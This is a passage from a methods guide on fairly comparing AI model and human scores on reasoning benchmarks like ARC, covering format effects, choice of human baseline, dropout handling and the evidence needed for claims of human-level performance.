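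A change on a single puzzle is weak evidence of a format effect, because a model's results can vary between runs. In Beger and colleagues' repeated runs, Claude Sonnet 4 was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52% of the puzzles, compared with 81% for o3. This randomness adds to both sides of the McNemar comparison, so it makes a real effect harder to detect but doesn't create a false one on average. The test also can't show whether format affects the model more than it affects people, which is what *d* measures.

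### What to do when the human text score is missing

Most existing studies have only three of the four scores. They can show how format affects the model and how the model compares with people on pictures, but not how the model compares with people on text, and they can't be used to estimate *d*.

If people's score on text is missing, the possible range for a model's lead over them is too wide to be useful without further assumptions. On ConceptARC, o3 scored 77.1% from text. People could score anywhere from 0% to 100% from text, so o3's lead could be anywhere from −22.9 to 77.1 points.

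A plausible assumption narrows it. If people do no better with digits than with pictures, their text score is at most 73%, and

**77.1 − 73 = 4.1 ≤ M(text) − H(text) ≤ 77.1**

In their ARC study, Zhang and colleagues describe spatial patterns as tedious for people to infer from text. They didn't test this, but it would be surprising if it were false. To match o3 from text, people would have to score about four points higher with digits than with pictures.

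So o3 was probably ahead of people on text, but the size of its lead is unknown. Even the lower limit is uncertain, because both scores have a margin of error. An evaluator shouldn't estimate the lead using a format effect from another task, such as the digit matrices, which don't require people to find the objects.

Even a small pilot would be better than an assumption. If 50 people each tried five of the tasks as digits and solved 40% of them, o3's lead would be about 37 points, though chance could shift that by roughly seven or eight points either way. The pilot would narrow the range for o3's lead from 73 points to about 15.

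### Whose score is the human baseline?

*H-ARC* tested 1,729 people on all 800 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The earlier study by Johnson and colleagues tested 95 people on 40 of the training tasks. Together they provide at least six different human scores for what people loosely call ARC:

| Tasks | What counts as success | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 training tasks with small grids | Solved within three attempts | 83.8 |
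| All 400 training tasks | Solved within three attempts | 76.2 |
| All 400 evaluation tasks | Solved within three attempts | 64.2 |
| All 400 evaluation tasks | Solved within two attempts | 60.2 |
| All 400 evaluation tasks | Solved on the first attempt | 47.8 |
| All 400 evaluation tasks | Solved by at least one of about ten people | 98.8 |

The familiar human average of 64% on the evaluation tasks is for three attempts, so it is the wrong baseline for most published model scores, which are based on one or two. A model that solved 62% of the tasks with two attempts would be slightly below that average but slightly above the human average for two attempts.

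The average also depends on who took part and what they were paid for. Participants came from an online work platform and received $10 whether or not their answers were right, plus a possible $1 bonus for solving one randomly chosen task and describing the solution. The researchers think different pay, more time pressure or a broader group of people could have produced a different average.

Their treatment of dropouts is a good model for handling missing data. The researchers calculated the average score twice, first assuming that participants would have failed every task they left undone, then assuming that they would have solved them all. This gave a range of 55.9% to 68.9% for the evaluation tasks. Both assumptions are unrealistic, as the researchers say, but the true average for this group is unlikely to be far outside that range.

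Some evaluators use human scores from another benchmark instead of testing people. Unsal and Akkus had no human scores for *EasyARC*, so they took the range from *H-ARC*'s training tasks, 73.3% to 77.2%, and expected people to do considerably better on *EasyARC*'s easier puzzles. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't measure it, and it is based on different tasks that allowed three attempts each.

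K. Wei and colleagues (2025) call for more rigorous and transparent human baselines. McCaslin and colleagues cite them as complaining that developers describe models as "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. Under the *STREAM* checklist, a report should give the size and origin of the human sample, the participants' scores, how the evaluator got them to perform, and any differences between their test and the model's. If nobody tested people, the report should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

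Cowley and colleagues add advice on running the human test. Members of the research team shouldn't take part, since they know how the task is supposed to work. Participants should get the puzzles in random order, with some easy ones mixed in to detect people who aren't paying attention. As an example of what can go wrong, they mention a claim, based on a single human annotator, that a program had beaten humans at classifying images.

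In their own experiment, 134 people and an image classifier learned to recognise objects that were made up so that people couldn't draw on past experience. Blurred reminders reduced the need to memorise the objects. On the harder trials, the classifier was right 80% of the time about objects it had seen five times, compared with 72% for people. For objects seen only once, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, while people's was 70%. An overall average would have hidden that each did better in one of these conditions.

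The answer key can also be a problem. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, asked 117 people to answer questions from nine benchmarks, mostly about social and moral judgement. They agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, which is below chance. A model that scores 90% on such a test may be better than people at predicting the answer key without being better at social judgement. But participants rated each option on a sliding scale instead of choosing one, so part of the disagreement could come from the format. Disputed answers are much less of a problem for ARC because each puzzle has one intended grid, and Ying and colleagues say their advice may not apply to it in the same way.

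### What each claim needs

Ying and colleagues also distinguish human-level performance, which means scoring as well as people, from human-like performance, which means showing similar errors and uncertainty. A model could have either without the other, so the table lists them separately. Finding no significant difference in scores isn't enough to show human-level performance, since a small study might miss a large gap. The evaluator should decide in advance how far below people a model may score and still count as human-level.

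| Claim | Minimum evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is better than people at general reasoning | Scores for both on the same new puzzles in at least two equivalent formats, a separate reading test, and a similar result on another kind of problem | People are ahead in a format that both can read well |
| The model handles novelty as well as people do | Unpublished puzzles with new rules, several sets of unfamiliar symbols, and people's scores after the same changes | The model loses much more than people when the symbols or rules are new |
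| The model performs at human level | A clearly described group of people, the same puzzles, attempts, tools and marking, a stated format for each side, and a margin of error small enough to rule out a meaningful deficit | The model falls short of people by more than the agreed margin |
| The model reasons in a human-like way | The evidence for each puzzle of which answers people and the model give, how their errors compare, and whether the same changes make puzzles harder for both | Similar averages come from different errors or different difficult puzzles |
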